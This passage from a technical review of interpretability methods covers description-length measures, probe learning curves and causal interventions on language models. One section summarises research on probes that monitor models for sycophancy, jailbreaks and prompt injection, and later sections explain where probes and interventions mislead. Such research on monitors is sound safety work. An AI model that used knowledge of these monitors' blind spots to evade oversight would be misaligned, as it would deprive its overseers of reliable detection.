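With 60 digits, the autoencoder has the shortest codelength. With 31,936 digits, the CIFAR features need less than half as many bits as either alternative. On ELMo, layer 0 has the shortest codelength at 461 words and by far the longest at 474,838. As with the noisy copy of the label, a probe learns quickly from the autoencoder or layer 0 but then stops improving, because the autoencoder's eight numbers probably leave out some of what distinguishes the digits, and layer 0 contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.

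Codelength and held-out loss can also give different results at the same training set size. At 31,936 digits, the raw pixels have a lower loss than the autoencoder but a slightly longer code, because codelength also counts their high loss on smaller training sets. Sample complexity is also lower for the pixels, since they reach the target and the autoencoder doesn't. At 461 words, layers 0 and 1 of ELMo have almost the same loss, but layer 0's code is 12% shorter.

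At the small dataset sizes, none of the three representations reached the target. Loss and codelength still rank them, while sample complexity and surplus description length give only lower bounds. Whitney and colleagues see this as a main advantage of the two new measures, because researchers can see from a lower bound that it is too early to compare the representations. They accept that accuracy at a fixed dataset size may be the right measure if no more data will ever be available, and that mutual information may be right if data are unlimited and free.

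### Choosing the target and estimating the curve

The new measures require someone to choose ε. For shared benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its held-out loss as the target. For a practical system, they suggest the performance it needs, such as 80% accuracy for an object detector. If the target is below the lowest loss that the data allow, both measures are infinite.

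These suggestions are for comparing representations of one task. Comparing two concepts in one representation raises a further problem, because their labels may differ in entropy. If a concept is so rare that its label has an entropy of 0.29 bits, a probe that always predicts the concept's overall frequency meets a target loss of 0.3 bits, so the concept's sample complexity is practically zero. One solution is to set the target as a fraction of each label's entropy. A target of 30% would mean 0.3 bits for a balanced concept and about 0.09 bits for the rare one.

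Reliable estimates can take a lot of data. Whitney and colleagues prove that with K independent datasets of M + 1 examples each, the estimated surplus description length is wrong by at most

M √(ln(2M/δ) / 2K)

with probability 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and falls as n grows, and that the sample complexity is below M. If M and K are both 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the estimate takes about a million labels and can still be wrong by 73. Such an error could hide the difference between surplus lengths of 90 and 210. In their own experiments, they drew repeated subsets from a single dataset, with four or eight repetitions at each size, and tested 10 to 20 sizes. This is far cheaper, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

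### Excess description length

*Excess description length* (EDL) avoids the choice of target by using the loss that the trained model actually reaches. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training label just before it trains on that label, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The first term is an online codelength. The second is the number of bits the finished model would need for n new labels.

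The definition suits fine-tuning, where retraining a large model from scratch on every block would take a lot of compute. The losses ℓᵢ come from the first pass of an ordinary training run, and the developers may make more passes over the same data before measuring L_test.

Donoway and colleagues relate EDL to a version of surplus description length that uses L*, the lowest loss any setting of the model's weights can reach, as its target:

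EDL = SDL − n · (L_test − L*)

EDL is therefore never larger than this surplus, and the two are equal if training finds the best possible weights. EDL is easier to measure because it uses L_test, which anyone with a test set can measure, while L* is usually unknown.

But L_test changes as training continues, so the reference point changes too. The table shows the EDL for the two example probes if the researchers stop after different numbers of labels.

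| Labels used | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 − 50 = 50 bits | 100 − 90 = 10 bits |
| 200 | 150 − 40 = 110 | 190 − 140 = 50 |
| 400 | 190 − 40 = 150 | 330 − 120 = 210 |
| 800 | 230 − 80 = 150 | 450 − 80 = 370 |

At 100 and 200 labels, the harder concept has the lower EDL because B has barely begun to learn it. EDL measures how much a model has learned, so a low value can mean either that there was little left to learn or that learning has barely started. Donoway and colleagues accordingly say that a lower EDL implies fewer examples *for a given test performance*. Anyone comparing two concepts by EDL should check that both models ended at a similar loss.

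EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of gradient descent that start from the same weights and use the same data, but one has a tenth of the other's learning rate. If both reach the same final loss, the slower run has the higher EDL because its predictions took longer to improve. A poorly chosen learning rate could therefore make a concept look hard. They recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison, or varying it deliberately.

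### What the toy cases show

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to illustrate how EDL should behave. They don't expect real networks to follow these cases exactly.

When labels are drawn at random from k options, independently of the inputs, encoding each one takes about log₂ k bits, both during training and for new labels afterwards, so the EDL is about zero no matter how long the model trains. The EDL can be negative if memorizing the training labels makes the model overconfident on new inputs. Random labels are therefore a useful check on the method, as long as they are drawn separately for each example, unlike Hewitt and Liang's word tags.

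A single example can teach a model a lot. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and each rule predicts a different one of eight labels for some input. The correct label then has a probability of 1/8, so the loss on that example is 3 bits. Training on the example rules out the other seven rules. If the remaining rule always determines the label, the loss on new examples falls to zero, and the EDL from this one example is 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues call this *hypothesis collapse* and use it to explain how a few examples can bring out an ability that a pre-trained model already has, since training only has to identify which of the model's abilities the task requires.

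Their formal statement of this case applies only when exactly one rule fits the observed label and the rules divide evenly among the possible labels, which requires as many labels as rules. They also argue that a yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" has a loss of 3 bits and identifies the rule. But "no" is much more likely and rules out only one of the eight, so the label provides 0.54 bits on average. No yes-or-no label can provide more than 1 bit on average, so a model that has many rules to choose from generally needs several examples.

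Format can also distort the measurement. If the fine-tuning data requires answers in a set form, such as "The answer is X", a model has to learn the form as well as the answers. Donoway and colleagues assume, as an approximation, that the loss on each part falls to zero in a straight line, so each part adds half its initial loss times the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose the format starts at 2 bits and takes 50 examples, which adds 50 bits. Two concepts both start at 1 bit, but one takes 20 examples and adds 10 bits, while the other takes 40 examples and adds 20 bits. The totals are 60 and 70 bits, so the second concept looks only slightly harder although it took twice as many examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

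Rare cases hardly affect the total. A rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. Every measure based on average loss has this problem, which matters for safety because two candidate values may lead to different behavior only in unusual situations.

In the last case, the task consists of K equally common facts, and the model learns each from one example. EDL per example first rises, because each new fact lowers the loss on future examples. It peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times K, then falls as most examples repeat known facts. For an ability that the model already has, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start. They propose using this difference to distinguish teaching from eliciting. Doing so requires measuring EDL at several dataset sizes.

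### Agreement by definition

EDL is close to a quantity researchers were already using. Voita and Titov had proposed estimating the "model cost" in the online code as the online codelength minus the loss of the probe trained on all the data. For probes A and B this gives 150 and 370 bits, the same as their EDLs at 800 labels and their surplus description lengths with a target of 0.1 bits.

The three measures differ only in what they subtract. Model cost uses the finished probe's loss on the transmitted labels, EDL uses its loss on new labels, and surplus description length uses a chosen target. If probe A had memorized some labels, so that its loss was 0.05 bits on its training labels and 0.1 on new ones, its model cost would be 190 bits and its EDL 150. If a probe doesn't overfit and the target is its final loss, all three measures are nearly equal.

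Codelength, model cost, surplus description length, EDL and sample complexity can all be calculated from one learning curve, so a study that finds one concept harder than another by all five may not have five independent pieces of evidence. If the probe was badly suited to the concept, or the labels allowed a shortcut, all five numbers would be wrong. Their agreement does suggest that the ranking doesn't depend much on the target or the amount of data, which matters because real learning curves sometimes cross.

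The variational code gives evidence that is partly independent of the online code, because it trains the probe differently but uses the same representations and labels. Neither code can show whether the model uses the concept.

### Learning curves for safety concepts

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured learning curves for concepts that matter in monitoring language models. They probed 20 pre-trained models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and used between 32 and a million labels. The six concepts were:

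- *Truth*: whether a short factual statement is true.
- *Sycophancy*: whether a claim by the user, with which the assistant agrees, is false.
- *Policy violation*: whether some content breaks a given rule.
- *General harm*: whether a request is harmful.
- *Jailbreak*: the same question for a request inside text meant to make a model comply.
- *Prompt injection*: the same question for a request hidden in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

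Wu and Wei built new datasets because existing ones were too small or too easy. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier based only on which words occurred could largely separate the labels. A probe trained on such data may have a steep learning curve because of the vocabulary and not because the model has computed the concept. In the new datasets, the examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the same man serves in the United States Army in one example and in the United States Marine Corps in the other.

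They measured a probe's error E as the probability that it scores a random negative example above a random positive one, so that chance is 0.5. This ignores how confident the probe is, and E can't be summed into a codelength. For the probe they studied most, which reads every layer at every token, they fitted two equations:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. The first equation gives the probe's error with a million labels, which serves as a floor. The second describes how the error falls from 0.5 toward that floor as D grows. The error is halfway there after B/√N labels, so larger models need fewer labels.

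The table shows the fitted constants for the Qwen2.5 models. Its last columns show the measured number of labels at which the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model reached each of three target errors. These numbers are sample complexities computed with E instead of the loss.

| Concept | A | α | B | E = 0.20 | E = 0.15 | E = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.41 | 112 | 96 | 330 | 920 |
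| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.19 | 111 | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.41 | 1,326 | 870 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.16 | 2,388 | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.21 | 2,135 | 5,000 | 61,000 | not reached |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.22 | 3,427 | 6,200 | 16,000 | not reached |

Here the learning curves of different concepts cross within a single model, so which concept is easier for the model can depend on the target error. Sycophancy takes more than three times as many labels as prompt injection to reach an error of 0.20, but fewer than half as many to reach 0.10. Jailbreak is slightly easier than truth at 0.20 and much harder at 0.15.

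The table also suggests that sycophancy is much easier to detect than truth, but the two datasets use different facts. Wu and Wei built the sycophancy conversations only from facts that a small chat model judged correctly, so that dataset probably contains better-known facts. The assistant also agrees with the claim in every conversation, so the sycophancy label depends only on whether the claim is false. A short learning curve for this label doesn't show that a model represents an aim of pleasing the user.

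Comparing concepts by B alone is misleading. General harm and prompt injection have almost the same B, yet prompt injection needs nine times as many labels to reach an error of 0.10. One reason is that B, like EDL, measures progress towards each curve's own floor, and the two concepts have different floors. The other is that the second equation fits both concepts poorly, because their curves fall early and then flatten more gradually than it allows. When Wu and Wei added a constant for steepness, the typical deviation fell from 0.040 to 0.012 for general harm and from 0.045 to 0.015 for prompt injection.

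Small samples can be misleading about the harder concepts. For truth in the 7-billion-parameter model, the fitted equations give an error of 0.47 with 100 labels, which is close to chance, but the error falls toward a floor of about 0.09 as labels are added. Someone with only 100 labels might conclude that this model doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

Which probe works better also depends on the number of labels. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token did better than the all-layer probe with few labels and worse with many. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two learning curves for truth crossed at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 Wu and Wei had predicted from the smaller models. With a few hundred labels, the simpler probe is the safer choice, at least for truth.

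The equations can partly make up for missing labels if smaller models from the same family are available. When fitted to at least three smaller sizes, they predicted the next model's error at the largest number of labels to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Only 47% of predictions over whole learning curves were that close. Extending a curve to more labels worked about as well for the all-layer probe. Predictions for a million labels, made from results with up to 100,000, were within 0.02 in 52% of cases.

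These fits are for models that have only been pre-trained, while an auditor would usually examine a model after further training. Wu and Wei also tried the simpler probe on the chat versions of the seven Qwen2.5 models, with truth as the concept. The equations fitted to the pre-trained models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The later training had made truth easier to read at every size, so an auditor would have to measure the curve again on the model being audited.

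## Intervening on the model to test whether it uses a concept

A short learning curve shows that a concept is easy to read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the concept. To test for use, researchers change the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the output changes as it would if the concept had changed. They can erase the concept to test whether the model needs it. They can also replace the concept's value with its value from another input, to test whether changing the concept is enough to change the answer.

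### Erasing a concept

Most interventions assume that a concept lies along a direction in the space of activations, which a vector d of length 1 describes. The weighted sum d·h is then the position of an activation vector h along that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests whether one direction determines the language a model answers in, erases a direction by replacing h with

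h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is the average activation vector. Afterwards every input has the same position along d, so later layers can't use that direction to tell inputs apart. All perpendicular directions stay as they were. If a concept takes up several directions, researchers remove them together.

Removing any direction from a model's activations can lower its performance, so researchers repeat the test with random directions, ideally scaled to change the activations by the same amount. A drop in performance is evidence that the model uses the concept only if it is clearly larger than the drop from random directions.

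*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model then performed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on that property. Later work added that an erasure should be complete, removing all of the concept, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. One way to check completeness is to test whether the model's internal representations still distinguish the relevant inputs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this with pairs of questions that ask whether A causes B and whether B causes A.

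### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the model on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*, and copy part of the source's activations into the base's run. Copying a whole activation vector shows only that the relevant information is somewhere in it. To test one direction v, researchers copy only the position along v. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the change to the base's activations as

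Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Suppose the base is "The key next to the counter", the source is "The keys next to the counter", and the model has to continue with "is" or "are". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) for the base and (3, 4) for the source. Let v be (0.6, 0.8).

1. The base's position along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. The source's position is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.
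3. The change is (5 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).
4. The base's new activations are (3.8, 3.4).

The new position along v is 5, the same as the source's. The position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1, as it was for the base. If the later layers produce "are" whenever the position along v is above 3.5, the swap changes the model's answer from "is" to "are". If they use the perpendicular direction instead, the answer stays the same, even though a probe could use v to tell these two sentences apart.

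### Searching for the right directions

Swapping requires choosing a direction, and the one a probe finds may not be the one the model uses. *Distributed alignment search* instead chooses directions by how swapping along them affects the output. It starts from a hypothesis, written as a small algorithm, about the steps the network takes to solve a task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network receives two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. The search tests whether the network has a part that plays the role of "the left pair matches":

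1. Take a base such as AA BB, where both pairs match, and a source such as AC DD, where the left pair doesn't.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give "the left pair matches" the value it has for the source. The left pair now counts as different and the right pair as the same, so the algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no".
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs into new coordinates, copy the first k of these from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
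4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's, and repeat with many other pairs.

The researchers choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training changes only the rotation, not the network's weights.

The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new base–source pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. If they agree on 170 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 85%. Guessing on a yes-or-no task would score about 50%.

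This accuracy measures how well a hypothesis describes the model's current computation, so it is a different kind of quantity from a codelength or a number of examples. It can be 100% for a concept that took the model a million examples to learn, and at chance for one that the model could learn from ten examples but doesn't use. We can learn about hardness from interventions only by looking at the complexity of the *alignment map*, the function that turns the activations into coordinates in which the swap works. In ordinary distributed alignment search, this map is a rotation. If one concept needs only a rotation and another needs a deep nonlinear network, the second is harder to access, in much the same sense as a concept that only a large probe can read.

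### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the choice of map matters a great deal. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that gives the right answers on a task fits every network that also does. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
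- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If activations identify the input exactly, a flexible enough map can recover all the information about the input that the algorithm needs. The map can then send each swapped combination to an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. A perfect score would therefore show what the map can compute, but very little about the network.

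The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training could find one. On the matching task, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. Even on the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs.

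The result was even clearer in language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm keeps track of whether the giver is the person named first or second. With random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% on Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. Random networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

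The problem did show up in one check, where the nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new content is therefore more informative than testing on new combinations of the same content.

The same experiments suggest how interventions could measure hardness. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. The simplest map that works therefore became simpler as the model learned. But using this as a measure requires deciding how much complexity to accept for more accuracy, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to do so. They call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*: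 a linear map may miss concepts that the network stores in another form, while an unrestricted one finds any concept anywhere. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Codelength was one proposed solution, and one could similarly penalize an alignment map for its complexity in bits.

Allowing only linear maps may lose little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) reported no known case where a pre-trained large language model nonlinearly encodes a variable it uses. This may be partly because researchers have mostly looked with linear methods.

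### Why an accurate probe can point in an unused direction

Emneby and colleagues explain one way in which a probe goes wrong. They studied linear probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by minimizing the squared error. *Regularization* adds a penalty on large weights, here λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the activations are broken down into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

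w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the position along that direction and the concept, σ² is the variance along the direction, and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is zero, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In a finite sample, chance alone produces some covariance.

The following example has one direction with high variance and one with low variance.

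| | High variance | Low variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance c | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 10 |
| Weight with λ/n = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Now suppose the model uses the high-variance direction, and a source and a base differ by 2 along it and by 0.01 along the other direction. A swap along the unpenalized probe's direction moves the base's high-variance coordinate by only 0.0015, so the model's answer barely changes, whereas a swap along the penalized probe's direction moves that coordinate by almost 2.

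Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in two models. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the best predictor has to track the probability of each state. The other was Llama-2-7B, which they probed at layer 8 for the birth year of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. In Llama, they swapped positions between people and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to that of the person whose position was swapped in. For the penalized probe, they chose the λ that gave the best interventions. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

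| | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small transformer* | | | |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| *Llama-2-7B* | | | |
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

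In both models, the probe with the lowest loss was useless for intervening. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The penalized probe's direction was close to the one that alignment search found, although that search does not involve predicting the concept from the activations. Control was still only partial, with the typical error in the predicted decade falling from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the penalized probe and to 2.5 with alignment search.

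Testing the probes on new examples would have revealed the problem in one model but not the other. On Llama-2-7B, the unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the penalized probe's hardly changed. On the small transformer, the unpenalized probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the penalized one, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Codelength also depends on how well a probe predicts new labels, so it would probably count against the unpenalized probe on Llama-2-7B but in its favor on the small transformer.

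Regularization doesn't remove the need for interventions, because interventions were used to find the best λ. On Llama-2-7B, intervention loss fell and then rose as λ grew. The probe's loss on its training examples only rose, because that loss is always lowest with no penalty. Loss on new examples isn't a reliable guide either, since on the small transformer it was lowest for the unpenalized probe. The theory covers probes that predict numbers by squared error, and Emneby and colleagues leave the more common yes-or-no probes to later work.

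### What a truth probe weighs and what the model needs

A probe's direction can affect the output even though much of what the probe weighs may not. Tiwari and colleagues broke into components a truth probe from earlier work that was already known to have causal effects. They applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to answer incorrectly, judged factual statements as true or false.

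To break down the activations, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary (here, 16,384 entries). They ranked the components by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

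They then removed equal-sized sets of components and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 components from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing components that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown.

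The 27% figure overstates the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2% for the shared components and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. They had also chosen the shared components partly for their influence on the output, so we would expect some difference.

The probe's top components may have flipped few answers for a simpler reason. A component can line up closely with the probe but be almost inactive on these statements, so removing it changes little. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 components by how much they contributed to the probe's score, which depends on activity as well as alignment. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that lined up best. So the probe contained a good deal of information about what the model uses, but finding it required the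 components' activity as well as the probe's weights.

### Reading and intervening along the same direction

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods along a single direction, the average representation of text minus the average representation of images. It examined whether models that handle both images and text draw on vision when they reason about space in words. In one task, *navigate*, the model must decide whether a series of moves leads back to the start. In the control task, it must evaluate a logical expression.

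The probe predicted which of the two tasks an input belonged to, using only the input's position along the direction. In the intervention, Zhang and colleagues removed all or part of that position while the model worked on the tasks. BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images, and both feed into the same language layers. The table shows its understanding path.

| | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, understanding path |
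|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 73% |
| Share of the position removed | All | 30% |
| Extra loss on the spatial task | 33.2 points | −7.3 points (not significant) |

In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on *navigate* fell 27.6 points from 42%, and accuracy on the logical expressions rose 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had an effect as large. In BAGEL, removing half of the position instead of 30% still had no significant selective effect.

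This isn't a clean case of equally good probes with different causal results, for two reasons. First, the tasks are easy to tell apart because they use different words. Chameleon's perfect probe was at most about one standard deviation better than probes on random directions, whereas BAGEL's less accurate probe was 2.65 standard deviations better. Second, the probe tests which task the model has received, while the intervention tests how well it reasons about space.

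Chameleon's accuracy score of 14% on *Navigate*, a task with yes-or-no answers, suggests that the model often gave no valid answer after the intervention. Accuracy didn't fall on the control task, which also has two possible answers, so the intervention probably didn't disrupt the answer format in general, though it could still have done so on *Navigate*.

BAGEL may still use the spatial information in its understanding path, despite the null result. Removing 16 directions from that path lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the controls, so the spatial information may be mixed up with much else that the model needs. In the generation path, removing half of the position along a single direction had a selective effect of 16.8 points.

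A model's performance can also depend heavily on a direction that a probe can't read well. At layer 8 of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction lowered accuracy on a task about colored objects by 75.7 points and left a logic task intact. A probe on that direction could tell *navigate* from logical expressions only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Searching for the direction that best separates those two tasks would therefore not have found the one that controlled performance.

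### How interventions fail to find a concept

An intervention with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, because the researchers may have tested the wrong direction. On Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues at first found no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They had estimated the direction from the model's table of token vectors or from made-up sequences of image tokens. When they re-estimated it from real images run through the model, removing it lowered accuracy on *navigate* from 57.6% to 24.0% and left accuracy on the control task almost unchanged.

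The intervention may also be too weak or badly designed to change anything. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checks for this by intervening where it should work, pushing the activations towards a different answer at the point where the model gives its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no conclusion from its steering experiment. Without this check, the null result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model does not use the information the probe decoded.

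Erasure is often incomplete. In Chameleon-7B, at least three nearly perpendicular directions at layer 5 affect spatial reasoning, so removing one leaves the others in place. Later layers can also compensate for what was removed. Both problems make a concept seem less important than it is.

An intervention can also remove too much. In BAGEL's generation path, about half of the squared length of the activation vectors lies along the tested direction, mostly because of an offset that all inputs share. Zhang and colleagues' method shrinks each vector's whole component along this direction, including the offset, rather than only its deviation from the average. That may be why the intervention also lowered scores by 53.6 points on math word problems and 25.2 points on a logical reasoning test. These drops make it hard to attribute the damage to the loss of spatial information alone.

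### How interventions create an effect

A successful intervention can mislead too. Changing activations may produce combinations that never occur when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes *hidden pathways*, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can switch on. The output may then change as predicted, but through a mechanism the model never uses on natural inputs.

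In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could tell which successes depended on the units by switching them off after an intervention.

In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen ran alignment search on models with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes worked mostly through those pathways. Gradient descent had found a shortcut that was easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in the smallest model but 47 to 76% in one of the largest. High interchange accuracy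 alone is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a concept.

Rejecting interventions that move the activations far from their usual values failed as a safeguard on the pronoun task, where successful interventions through planted pathways kept activations, if anything, closer to normal than genuine successes did. As a better test, Liu and Chen forced each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

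They also applied this test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended mainly on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring about ordinary swaps and searches on simple grammatical tasks. However, when the planted pathway worked through unusual combinations of neurons that each stayed within their normal range, the test caught at most 2.6% of cases, so such failures could be common without anyone noticing. In one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of alignment search's remaining successes on the verb task as suspicious after Liu and Chen barred the search from the most important directions.

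### Linking two unrelated directions

An intervention can mislead even without a dormant pathway, by joining two directions that the model normally uses for separate purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject's gender is also present in the activations, but it doesn't influence this choice.

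A swap can make gender look important even when it has no effect on the verb. Suppose one activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and doesn't affect the verb. Another is −0.5 for both, since both are singular, and the model writes "are" when this second activation is above 0. Now swap along the direction halfway between the two, v = (0.71, 0.71), with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source. Their positions along v differ by 1.41, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base, moving it from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", and someone who looked only at the output might conclude that it makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

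Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a link if the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. They also found cases in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, they linked a subject's gender to the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for the "carry" in two-digit addition, which many people would expect the model to use. The search found two dimensions where a swap could change the tens digit as if the carry had changed. But within those dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. They took this as the mark of a spurious link. When they erased both dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of dimensions left it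 at 99.1%. The model's accuracy hardly depended on those dimensions, although another part of the network may have compensated.

Researchers disagree about how damaging such cases are. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that the direction a model uses may lie partly in the space that later layers ignore, so this alone doesn't make a result false. The gender example avoids that dispute because the subject's gender shouldn't affect a competent model's choice of verb number, whatever the geometry. It also shows that restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully resolve the non-linear representation dilemma.

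These errors mean that one high interchange accuracy is too little evidence that a model uses a concept, though they don't make probes a better test of use. The claim is much stronger if a swap changes the output as predicted on new content, erasing the same directions specifically damages outputs that depend on the concept, and intervening on random directions of the same size has neither effect. The carry found in Llama-3.1-8B passed the swap test but failed the erasure test.

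### Readable or not, used or not

Whether a probe can read a concept and whether the model uses it are separate questions, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model uses the concept | The model doesn't use the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **A linear probe can read it** | Birth year in Llama-2-7B, when the model names a decade | The subject's gender in Pythia-1B, when the model chooses "is" or "are" |
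| **A linear probe can't read it** | Symbols that some small recurrent networks store nonlinearly in order to repeat them | A label drawn at random for each input |

When a concept is readable and the model uses it, the model has already computed it. A short codelength and a successful intervention both reflect this.

A probe makes a concept look harder for the model than it is if the model uses the concept but the probe can't read it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear form. A more flexible probe or alignment map can fix this, but it might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the model.

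A concept that is neither readable nor used may be missing from the model, or it may be present in a form nobody has tested for. If it is missing, further training would have to teach it. Interventions can't distinguish these possibilities, because they need a direction or map to start from.

The remaining case, a concept that is readable but unused, matters most for predicting what a model will learn next. Whether a model uses a concept also depends on the task. For example, a model that ignores gender when choosing a verb still needs it to choose between "he" and "she". Intervening on the current model would correctly show that gender doesn't influence the verb, even though a probe could easily read gender. If later training began to reward plural verbs after feminine subjects, the model would already have the information about gender, and only a training experiment could show how readily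 it would start to use it.

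## Fine-tuning experiments in which an easy concept competes with a harder one

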